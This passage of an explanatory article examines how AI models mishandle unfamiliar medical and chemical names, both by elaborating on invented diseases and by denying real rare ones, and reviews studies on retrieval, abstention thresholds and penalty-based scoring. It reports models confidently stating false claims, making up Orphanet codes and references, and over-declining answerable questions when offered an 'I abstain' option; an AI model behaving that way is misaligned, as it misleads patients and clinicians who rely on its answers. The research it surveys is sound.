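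The researchers then added an instruction to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty. The average rate fell from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o's rate, the lowest, fell from 53% to 23%. Making the models' choice of words less random had no significant effect. Every case contained a fabrication, so the study can't show whether the instruction also made the models doubt real tests and diseases. Wagner's results with a similar instruction suggest it might have.

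Omar and colleagues published a larger study in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026, which tested false medical claims rather than invented names. They gave 20 models real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from social media, and cases written by doctors. The models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, but nearly half of those in the discharge notes and about 9% of those in the social media posts. Adding that a senior doctor endorsed the claim raised acceptance slightly, while adding that everybody believed it lowered acceptance to about 12%.

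Omar's explanation, quoted in Nurse.org's *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease*, is that models make more such errors when a text "looks professional and written as a doctor writes". Malkoç (2026), in *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, proposes as a hypothesis to test that clinical wording has a similar effect on people because they take fluent terminology as a sign of competence. The wording may not explain the whole gap between hospital notes and social media. Models can also learn from published rebuttals of online myths, but nobody had published a rebuttal of a recommendation that the researchers had just written.

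A hospital note is also more likely to be true than a social media post, so it makes sense for a model to give it more weight. But a mistake in a note can do more damage, because a doctor may act on it the same day.

### How many errors could change a treatment

An error rate doesn't show how much harm the errors could do. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tried to separate serious errors from minor ones. They asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics without letting them search the web. Twenty questions were about something invented, and another 25 were realistic but included an invented detail, such as a non-existent brace listed among real ones.

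The table gives the share of all 500 replies with each kind of error. One reply could have several.

| Possible consequence | Example | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|
| A change in treatment | Instructions for a treatment protocol that doesn't exist | 13.0% |
| Wasted time or money | Specifications of a brace that nobody makes | 19.6% |
| Difficulty in checking | A reference that leads nowhere | 84.0% |

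By the broadest count, 89.8% of replies contained an error. Most of these errors were references that the researchers' software couldn't confirm, sometimes only because a database failed to respond. The models differed much less in their rates of errors that could change a treatment (10% to 16%) than in their overall error rates (73% to 100%).

Those serious errors occurred in 26.7% of replies to questions with an invented element and in 1.8% of replies to the others. Much of this difference comes from the scoring. A reply could count as describing an invented protocol only if the question contained an invention, and 57 of the 65 replies with serious errors were of this kind. The other serious errors were wrong numbers and one outdated claim, which could occur in any reply. They appeared in 5 of 225 replies to questions with an invention and 5 of 275 replies to the rest, or about 2% of each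 group. So the models often elaborated on inventions that users supplied, but a false premise did not noticeably increase their other serious errors.

Software did most of the scoring. It counted a reply as accepting an invention if the reply was at least 500 characters long and contained none of 36 patterns that indicate doubt. A long reply that denied the protocol's existence would count as accepting it unless the denial matched one of the patterns. Relaxing the rule about doubt altogether raised the share of serious replies only from 13.0% to 14.4%, but that check doesn't show how many denials were miscounted.

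Serious errors clustered by question, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean that the question alone determined the result. Part of this clustering comes from the scoring, since only certain questions could produce an invented protocol. Still, a dentist who checks one chatbot's answer against another's may get the same mistake twice.

The study includes 55 questions with no invented element. Some models may have answered these by denying that a real appliance or technique exists, but none of the seven error categories covers this mistake, so the published rates don't include it.

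### When a model denies a real disease

Models that dismiss real rare diseases as invented could affect many people. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues counted 6,172 rare diseases in the Orphanet database and estimated that 3.5% to 5.9% of people worldwide, or 263 to 446 million, have one at any given time. About four fifths of them have one of the 149 most common rare diseases, which models are more likely to recognise. The other 50 to 100 million or so have rarer conditions.

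Many people with rare diseases have already waited years for a diagnosis. EURORDIS, a European alliance of patient organisations, surveyed 6,507 patients in 41 countries and reported in 2024 that they had waited an average of 4.7 years between their first symptoms and a confirmed diagnosis. Long delays were more common among women, people whose symptoms began in childhood or adolescence, and people who were first misdiagnosed.

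No published case seems to describe a patient harmed because a chatbot denied that a rare disease or a drug exists. The harm is an inference from what dismissal and delay already do to patients. Suppose a woman reads about a rare disease on a patients' forum and recognises her symptoms. She asks a chatbot about the disease and it replies that no such disease exists, so she never mentions it to her doctor. If she has it, the reply may have added months or years to her wait for a diagnosis.

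If a chatbot wrongly said that a rare condition didn't exist, the error would do the most harm to people who know only the condition's name. It would matter less to a parent with a geneticist's letter, who has better evidence and someone to call.

The lack of published cases is weak evidence that harm from false rejections is rare. Anyone can demonstrate a false acceptance in a minute by asking about an invented name, and the reply is amusing enough to report. A patient notices a false rejection only if she later learns that the disease was real and remembers what the chatbot replied, and the woman in the example might never learn this.

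Language models can also shorten the search. DeepRare, a system described in 2025 by researchers in Shanghai, combines a language model with searches of medical literature and case records. Given only a patient's symptoms, it ranked the correct rare disease first in 57% of cases, compared with about 33% for the next-best method. Newer models may well do better. But every patient in such a test has a real disease, so a system could score well and still accept an invented one such as Casper-Lew syndrome. The score also doesn't show whether the system missed a disease because it rated others as more likely or because it had no information about the correct one.

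A model useful for diagnosis has to suggest diseases most doctors have never seen. Training it to treat unfamiliar names as doubtful could therefore stop it from giving some of its best answers.

### What it means for a compound to exist

The distinction between real and invented things is less clear in chemistry, because chemists can name a substance that nobody has made. A chemist can work out what an unfamiliar systematic name means because it describes the molecule in enough detail to draw it, whereas a disease name such as Bangstad syndrome doesn't describe the disease.

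Three names show the difference.

| Name | What it refers to | Is "no such compound" a good reply? |
|---|---|---|
| Penguinone | A real compound | No, it is false |
| 18-butyl-10-ethyl-7-methyl-14-propyltriacontane | A possible molecule that probably nobody has made | No, because the name is valid |
| 2,2,2-trimethylpropane | Nothing, because the structure is impossible | Yes, with the reason |

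The name "penguinone" sounds like a joke and partly is one, because chemists chose it for the compound's penguin-shaped structural diagram. The systematic name is 3,4,4,5-tetramethylcyclohexa-2,5-dien-1-one. A model that had learned nothing about "penguinone" could still draw the molecule from the systematic name. Few compounds have a memorable nickname. The CAS Registry, the largest catalogue of chemical substances, has more than 200 million entries, and little is published about many of them beyond a structure and a mention in a patent or a supplier's list.

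The second name describes a chain of 30 carbon atoms with four side branches. "18-butyl" means a four-carbon branch on the eighteenth atom of the chain, and the other three branches are named the same way. The molecule has 40 carbons in total. The name follows the naming rules, and the molecule is chemically possible.

An arbitrarily chosen molecule with 40 carbon atoms and 82 hydrogen atoms is almost certainly in no registry, because those atoms can form about 62 trillion different structures, even without counting mirror images. Even a registry of a billion such structures would cover fewer than one in 60,000 of them. A good reply would describe the molecule's structure and add, "I know of no record of anyone making it." Inventing a measured boiling point would be a mistake, but a calculated estimate would be fine if labelled as one.

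The third name, 2,2,2-trimethylpropane, gives one carbon too many bonds. Propane is a chain of three carbons, so the middle one already has two bonds to its neighbours. "2,2,2-trimethyl" attaches three more carbons to it, which makes five bonds, but carbon in such a compound forms only four. A model can therefore justify denying that the compound exists without relying on whether it recognises the name. It should still mention 2,2-dimethylpropane, a real gas, because the user may have typed an extra "2" and changed "di" to "tri" to match.

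A name that breaks a naming rule can still refer to a real substance. "2-ethylpropane" is wrong because chemists must name a molecule after its longest carbon chain, which here has four carbons, not three. But any chemist can draw the molecule from that name and see that it is 2-methylbutane, a common solvent. Denying that 2-ethylpropane exists would therefore be a false rejection.

Drug names are less systematic than chemical names but more systematic than disease names. The World Health Organization assigns generic names with standard endings, called stems, such as "-mab" for antibodies. In 2021 it stopped using "-mab" for new antibodies and introduced four other stems, including "-mig" for antibodies with more than one target. Rilvegostomig, an experimental cancer drug, has this newer ending. Someone who had learned only the old one might think a tester had invented the name.

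### Comparing the harms

When a model accepts an invented drug, brace or chemical as real, the mistake often meets a practical obstacle because no one can supply the product. An orthodontist who tries to order the invented brace will lose some time and then discover the mistake, which is why Allaf and Ozcan rate that error as less serious than an invented protocol. That obstacle is missing when the invention leads to something people can actually do. Blue-light glasses are widely sold, and a dentist could carry out an invented protocol with ordinary equipment.

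False rejection usually leads people to do nothing, so nothing reveals the mistake. Suppose a patient in a trial of rilvegostomig arrives at an emergency department with severe diarrhoea. Drugs of this kind can make the immune system attack the bowel, and the patient may need steroids promptly. If a chatbot tells the doctor that no such drug exists, the doctor may assume the name in the patient's notes is misspelled and treat an infection instead. Similarly, a warehouse worker told that the chemical named on a leaking drum doesn't exist might assume the label is a misprint and handle the drum without gloves.

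These two hypothetical examples show that rejecting something real can do as much damage as accepting something invented. The table compares some likely cases.

| Mistake | Possible harm | Can it be put right? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting an invented eye condition | Delayed treatment of an infection | Usually | The patient |
| Accepting an invented treatment protocol | Unsuitable treatment | Sometimes not | The patient |
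| Accepting an invented brace or compound | A wasted order or experiment | Yes, for the price of the time | The clinic or laboratory |
| Denying a real rare disease | A longer wait for a diagnosis | Not if the disease has progressed | The patient and family |
| Denying a real drug in a patient's notes | A missed side effect | Sometimes not | The patient |

Neither mistake is always worse, so a developer who used one set of penalties for every case would get some of them badly wrong. How serious a mistake is depends mainly on what the person will do next and how soon somebody else will check. Even a reply of "I don't recognise this name" has a drawback in the emergency department, where the doctor has little time.

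In most rows the patient bears the harm, although someone else chose how cautious the model should be. Pablo Young, a doctor in Buenos Aires, made a similar point about bixonimania to La Nación, saying that the health system pays, the patient takes the risk, and responsibility gets diluted. Google responded that Gemini recommends consulting a professional on sensitive matters. That is reasonable advice for people who can get an appointment, but some people probably ask chatbots because they can't. According to OpenAI figures in the same article, more than 230 million people ask chatbots health questions every week.

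The two mistakes also affect different people. Anyone can come across an invented disease, because a web page or a careless question is enough to introduce one. False rejection mostly affects people whose diseases, medicines or languages seldom appear in training text. Konzo, for example, is a sudden, permanent paralysis of the legs that affects poor rural communities in Africa who live on badly processed bitter cassava. The name comes from a language of the Congo, but local people in northern Mozambique called the disease mantakassa during an outbreak in 1981. A model might recognise "konzo" and reject "mantakassa", and the person asking about mantakassa is less likely to have a specialist nearby who could correct the error.

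Nobody has measured how often this happens with disease names, but the Polish experiments showed that a model can fail on names that are well known in their own country. A web search may not help either if local doctors have published little about the disease.

Publicity about fakes could make this worse. Malkoç applies the liar's dividend to medicine, the idea that public awareness of fabrications makes authentic evidence easier to dismiss. If bixonimania leads doctors and developers to distrust every odd name with two papers behind it, the patients harmed will include people with diseases like Bangstad syndrome, which has even less written about it.

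## Ways to tell the two apart better

Making a model more suspicious of odd names protects some patients from invented information but can keep others from getting real information. To reduce both mistakes, a developer has to raise the model's sensitivity, meaning its ability to tell real names from invented ones. That takes information the model's replies don't already use, either from outside the model, as with a web search, or from its internal signals. Changing the scoring or instructions mostly moves the threshold for doubting a name, which is still useful if the model declines the right questions.

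### Looking the name up

A registry can provide information that a model did not learn in training. Orphanet lists Bangstad syndrome but not Casper-Lew syndrome, even if the two names seem similar to a model. Suppose that a registry lists 95% of real diseases and that 1% of invented names match an entry by accident. A judge who accepted only listed names would have a d′ of about 4, compared with 1.03 for the illustrative judge who relied on familiarity.

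What a database entry proves depends on who can add one. PubChem is a public chemical database run by the US National Institutes of Health, and Crossref registers identifiers for publications.

| Registry | What an entry shows | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Orphanet | An editor accepted a description of the disease | New or undescribed diseases, local names, some synonyms |
| PubChem | Somebody submitted a record of the structure | Most possible molecules, many nicknames |
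| Crossref | A publisher registered the document | Older papers, many books and court cases, documents registered elsewhere |

PubChem lists more than 100 million compounds, but some of its records come from patents and suppliers' catalogues, so an entry doesn't prove that anyone has made the compound. A Crossref entry shows that a paper exists, but its contents may still be false. A chatbot can also attach a real identifier to an invented title, so a checker has to compare the title and authors with the record.

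Which registry a model searches also matters. Hospitals record diagnoses with the International Classification of Diseases, but *RDMA* (Wu, Sun and Cross, 2025) reports that more than half of Orphanet's codes have no direct equivalent there. A model that searched only the hospital codes would miss many real diseases.

### When a missing entry justifies a denial

Of 10,000 names in ordinary use, the illustrative judge found 5,880 real names and 180 invented ones unfamiliar. Suppose a model looks up these unfamiliar names in a registry that contains none of the invented ones. The table shows how likely a name with no entry is to be real.

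| Share of the real names listed | Real names with no entry | Invented names with no entry | Chance that a missing name is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 588 | 180 | 77% |
| 95% | 294 | 180 | 62% |
| 99% | 59 | 180 | 25% |
| 99.9% | 6 | 180 | 3% |

Under the earlier rule, a model should deny that something exists only if there is less than a 10% chance that it is real. The registry would have to list about 99.7% of the real names for a missing name to justify a denial. Even a very good registry of diseases may fall short, because the names a model doesn't recognise tend to be the obscure ones that editors are also most likely to have missed. The official lists of bacterial species come much closer.

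The model is more likely to find a real name if it also searches for alternative spellings and longer names. GARD files Bangstad syndrome under a description of its symptoms, so a program that compared only main titles would miss it.

Finding an entry for a name is much stronger evidence than finding none. If the registry lists 95% of the real names and 1% of the invented ones, about 5,586 real names and two invented ones will have entries. The model can then treat a listed name as real. It can also read the entry instead of guessing the symptoms, which is just as useful.

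### Where searching fails

An open web search covers more than a registry, but nobody vets the results. The pages about bixonimania all led back to one inventor, so a model that counted pages would have mistaken one source for several. A model should check whether the sources describe different patients or experiments, and whether any of them comes from somebody other than the original author. Bangstad syndrome is real but would also fail this test, because its only known patients belong to a single family. In such a case, the model should describe the evidence as thin rather than call the disease fake.

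Searches in some languages return little even for real things. Orphanet translates its disease names into several European languages, but a family in northern Mozambique asking about mantakassa needs a search that recognizes it as a local name for konzo. An empty result in one language is weak evidence that a disease is invented until the model has also searched for its symptoms and for names in other languages.

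Some systems can't search. Jung and Gonen cite privacy, safety and limited computing resources as reasons, and list health and national security among the affected fields. A hospital may forbid its model to send patient details to an outside service. The hospital could still keep a copy of Orphanet on its own computers, which would help with disease names but not with recent news.

Search only helps if the system uses it. CJR explains that searching adds delay and expense, so chatbots rely on automatic rules to decide when to search, and companies don't disclose those rules. A familiarity signal, even a mediocre one, is well suited to this decision, because if it wrongly flags a real disease, the system just runs an unnecessary search. Brzezinka proposes using a probe this way because it works before the model has written anything. In that study, methods that examined the finished answer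 predicted errors better on average, but they require the model to answer first.

### What studies of retrieval have measured

Jung and Gonen observed that search helped chatbots deal with invented names in ordinary use, but they didn't measure the effect. The nearest measurements come from systems that look up documents in a fixed collection, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, gave three commercial systems 1,000 documents and asked them 1,000 factual questions, three times each. Only 2–3% of the answers were wrong, compared with about 56% for a model without documents. For 18 of the questions, the collected document turned out not to contain the answer, so the systems should have declined. The table shows how often each system answered those questions. It also shows how often each declined the other 982, calculated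 from the published totals.

| System | Answered without a supporting document | Declined although a document had the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22.2% | About 2% |
| Gemini | 98.1% | About 0.2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 16.7% | About 10% |

OpenAI's system and CustomGPT.ai's were about equally good at declining questions when they had no supporting document, but CustomGPT.ai's declined five times as many questions that it could have answered. Gemini's system answered almost every question, whether or not it had a supporting document. A test of accuracy alone would have ranked Gemini's system first.

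These figures call for some caution because the researchers work for CustomGPT.ai and 18 questions are too few for precise rates. The other two systems were also told to decline when the documents lacked an answer, but CustomGPT.ai's system didn't receive that instruction. In addition, all the questions were about real things. Of the 53 unsupported answers from Gemini's system, 33 were correct, presumably from memory. If the system answered a question about an invented disease in the same way, it would describe something that doesn't exist.

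Retrieval can also make a model report diseases that a text doesn't mention. Wu and colleagues had models find mentions of rare diseases in text. On a collection called RareDis, Llama 3.3 70B without retrieval found 57% of the mentions, and 90% of its reports were right. With retrieved disease entries, it found 89% of the mentions, but only 13% of its reports were right. Wu and colleagues suspect that seeing the entries biased the model towards reporting diseases that weren't in the text.

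They then built a system that checks each candidate against its context. It found 76% of the mentions, and 87% of the mentions it reported were correct. The check matters because a real disease name can also refer to something else. In clinical notes, for example, "NPH" can mean normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, or a type of insulin, and earlier annotators had confused the two. The checking system used a different model, Mistral 24B, but it also did as well as or better than the simpler methods with other models.

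Although the task was to find diseases in a text rather than decide whether they exist, the same error is possible when a user asks about an invented disease and the search returns a real one with a similar name. The model has to confirm that the entry matches the name the user gave before using its contents. Wu and colleagues also found that models often made up Orphanet codes when they had no entries to consult, so a code in a reply is not evidence that the model looked it up.

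### Two decisions instead of one

Looking up a name in a registry helps, but many questions can't be checked that way. For those, most systems rely on one confidence score, which barely separates a wrong answer to an answerable question from an answer to a question that has no answer. Wagner therefore uses two scores.

1. An answerability score comes from a probe that reads the model's activity at the end of the question. It estimates whether the question has an answer.
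2. A confidence score comes from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer. It estimates whether the answer is right.

The model answers only if each score is above its own threshold. The first score should filter out fluent answers to unanswerable questions, and the second should filter out uncertain answers to sensible questions.

Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions, then used a separate set to check them against his two error limits (15% of the unanswerable questions and 50% of those the model would get wrong). He certified a policy only if he could conclude with 90% confidence that it met both limits. He then used a third set to measure how many right answers the policy kept. With Llama-3.1-8B, he certified all four policies.

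| Policy | Right answers kept |
|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Answerability threshold only | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| A learned combination of the two scores | 13 of 16 (81%) |

Using both scores clearly helped, but with 16 right answers, the last two rows differ by only one question. Wagner prefers separate thresholds because they let a developer report the two error rates separately. When he repeated the procedure with 100 random divisions of the questions, the two-threshold policy kept 59% of right answers on average and was certified 68 times, so the 75% was a fairly lucky result.

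Wagner could certify the policy on only two of five models. On Qwen2.5-3B, it accepted one of 28 unanswerable questions, but with so few questions, the true rate could be as high as 16%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it kept all 11 right answers but also let through 9 of 22 wrong ones, too many to rule out a true rate above the limit of 50%, which was already lenient. Wagner also tried tighter limits but could not certify any of them on any model, partly because the sets contained so few wrong answers.

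The two-threshold policy makes the model more sensitive to whether a question has an answer, which is different from whether a name is real. Many unanswerable questions in the test were philosophical, and a program that looked only at the words could identify them fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.87. Bangstad and Casper-Lew would probably both score low on answerability, because the model has learned little about either. A low score is a good reason to search or to reply "I don't recognise this name", but not to deny that the disease exists.

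### Making wrong answers cost something

The two-threshold policy works outside the model. Developers would prefer a model that declines to answer at the right times on its own. Kalai and colleagues propose changing how tests score models. Each question would state a confidence target, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points.

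If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. At 90%, it would average 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. At 75%, answering and declining have the same expected score.

Some school examinations have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add them to the main tests used to compare models, not just to special tests of made-up answers. They also want the instructions to state the target, because a single model could then, in principle, be best at every target by adjusting how readily it answers. If the penalty is hidden, the best model depends on which penalty the tester chose.

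Tests need to give credit for "I don't know" even when a model can search. Otherwise, the model still gains by guessing when a search finds nothing.

### Why a denial has to count as an answer

The scoring rule should also count a model's denial that an unfamiliar name is real as an answer, because a denial is a factual claim. PhantomBench and some other tests count denials as abstentions.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for denying that an invented disease exists and 0 for denying that a real one does, as if the model had abstained. If p is the probability that the disease is real, denial scores 1 − p on average, which is more than the 0 points for "I don't recognise this name" unless the disease is certainly real. Under a correct rule with t at 0.75, denying a real disease loses 3 points, so the expected score for denial is (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p.

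| Chance that the disease is real | Denial, if wrong denials count as abstentions | Denial, if they count as wrong answers | Non-recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.03 | −2.88 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Training under the faulty rule would favour denying that a disease exists even when it is 97% likely to be real. Under the correct rule, denial is worthwhile only if the chance that the disease is real is below 25%. Raising t to 0.9 makes the penalty for a wrong denial 9 points and lowers the limit to 10%, the same as under the earlier penalty rule.

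A grader has a milder form of the same fault if it gives full marks both for saying an invented name doesn't exist and for saying "I don't know", and has no separate penalty for denying that real names exist. It doesn't reward denial over "I don't know" but does nothing to discourage denial.

### Do models respond to the penalty?

Warning a model in the prompt that wrong answers lose points mostly doesn't get it to decline when it is unsure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical multiple-choice questions with several penalties and found that none ever chose "I don't know". On harder science questions, GPT-4o declined 4.9% of the time without a penalty and 20.8% when a wrong answer lost 100 points. A penalty that large should make a model decline unless it is more than 99% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that abstention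 stayed low as penalties rose, though scores improved when a program outside the model applied the rule for when to decline.

The most detailed test shows why a rise in abstention can mislead. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using scoring equivalent to the rule above. With the target at 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%.

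The models were responding to the words "I abstain" rather than to the scoring rule's penalty, since the target itself had almost no effect. With the extra line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the higher target also lowered abstention slightly.

The models had another problem besides misjudging their own knowledge. In another test, Moon told them the probability that an answer was right and asked whether to give it. Their responses averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the target and 1 means following it exactly.

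Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Moon reports that four leading models in a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the target rose. But at targets of 0.75 and 0.9, each would have scored higher by declining every question.

A program can apply the target instead. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected that figure using questions with known answers, and accepted the answer only if the corrected figure exceeded the target. This clearly helped at a target of 0.5. But when Moon made the correction on TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the method did worse at 0.75 than the simple "I abstain" line, so a correction based on common subjects may not hold for obscure ones.

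### Training a model to follow the target

Training can achieve things that prompting can't. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) traced the failure of an earlier attempt to a detail of the training method.

In this kind of training, a model attempts each question several times, and attempts that score above the group's average are made more likely. The usual method also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of the scores. Suppose half the attempts are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the scores are 1 and −3, each 2 points from the average. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, each 5 points from the average. Dividing by the spread turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the model can't learn that the mistake with the larger penalty was worse.

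He and colleagues left out the division and gradually reduced the largest rewards and penalties to keep training stable. Across eight tests, their smaller model then declined about 19% of questions at a target of 0.1 and 49% at 0.9. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, so it did respond to the target but still fell short of 90%.

The method worked much less well on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the smaller model got only about 5% right when it had to answer. Its accuracy fell short of the requested levels by an average of 38 percentage points, compared with 39 under ordinary training. Its average score was better than under ordinary training but still negative, so declining every question would have scored higher. He and colleagues note that errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, which leaves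 the model little basis for telling which ones it could answer.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes the general objection that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate its own chance of being right. In signal detection terms, a confidence target sets the threshold, but no penalty will make the model's confidence separate real diseases from invented ones if it doesn't already.

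Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their rule treats all errors as equally bad and has only one kind of "I don't know", whereas a useful reply might give part of the answer or ask what the user meant. The tests described here use questions about real things, so they don't show whether penalising false denials would reduce them.

### Wording the reply

Even a model that has no search tool and a poor sense of what it knows can avoid a false denial by expressing uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prefers this to a confident statement that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for Claude, says the model should admit when it lacks knowledge and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. If a model hadn't learned about Bangstad syndrome, flatly denying that it exists would go against both documents.

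Suppose a user who has misread a letter asks about "Bangsted syndrome". A good reply without a search might be:

> I don't recognise the name "Bangsted syndrome", so I can't tell you what it is or whether it exists. It may be a rare disease or a misspelling. The name looks like a surname, so I can't infer the symptoms from it. You could search Orphanet or GARD for it and for similar spellings such as "Bangstad" and "Bengsted", though I don't recognise those either. You could also ask whoever gave you the name.

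The reply offers the spellings as things to search for, without claiming that either is a disease.

Some names give clues to their meaning. "Hemophilia lymphoma", one of Jung and Gonen's invented terms, combines a bleeding disorder with a cancer of the immune system. A model could suggest that the phrase might mean lymphoma in somebody who has haemophilia, as long as it adds that it is guessing from the words and doesn't recognise the phrase as a diagnosis. It shouldn't give symptoms or survival rates, because a user could easily take those as facts about a known disease.

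A reply that admits ignorance should also stop there. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions and found false or made-up claims in 17.2% of them. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%. In one of their examples, Qwen 3 8B responded to a question about the invented "Delta Air train crash" by saying that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. It then described a train derailment near Atlanta's airport that had supposedly grounded a Delta plane in 2017. A user might trust the second statement more because the reply began by admitting ignorance. Graders should therefore check every claim in a reply, including any that follow "I don't know".

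If the model has searched, it should state where it searched and what it found: "I found no entry for this name in Orphanet or GARD." If it has good grounds for denying that something exists, it should give them. "Researchers made up Casper-Lew syndrome to test chatbots" is more useful than "That doesn't exist", because the user can check that explanation.

In Moon's experiment, the models declined most questions once the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply, and raising the target then changed almost nothing. A prompt that gives a model a polite way to say it doesn't recognize a disease could likewise lead it to say so about diseases it could have described correctly. A developer should try the prompt on obscure real diseases as well as invented ones, and count how many correct descriptions disappear.
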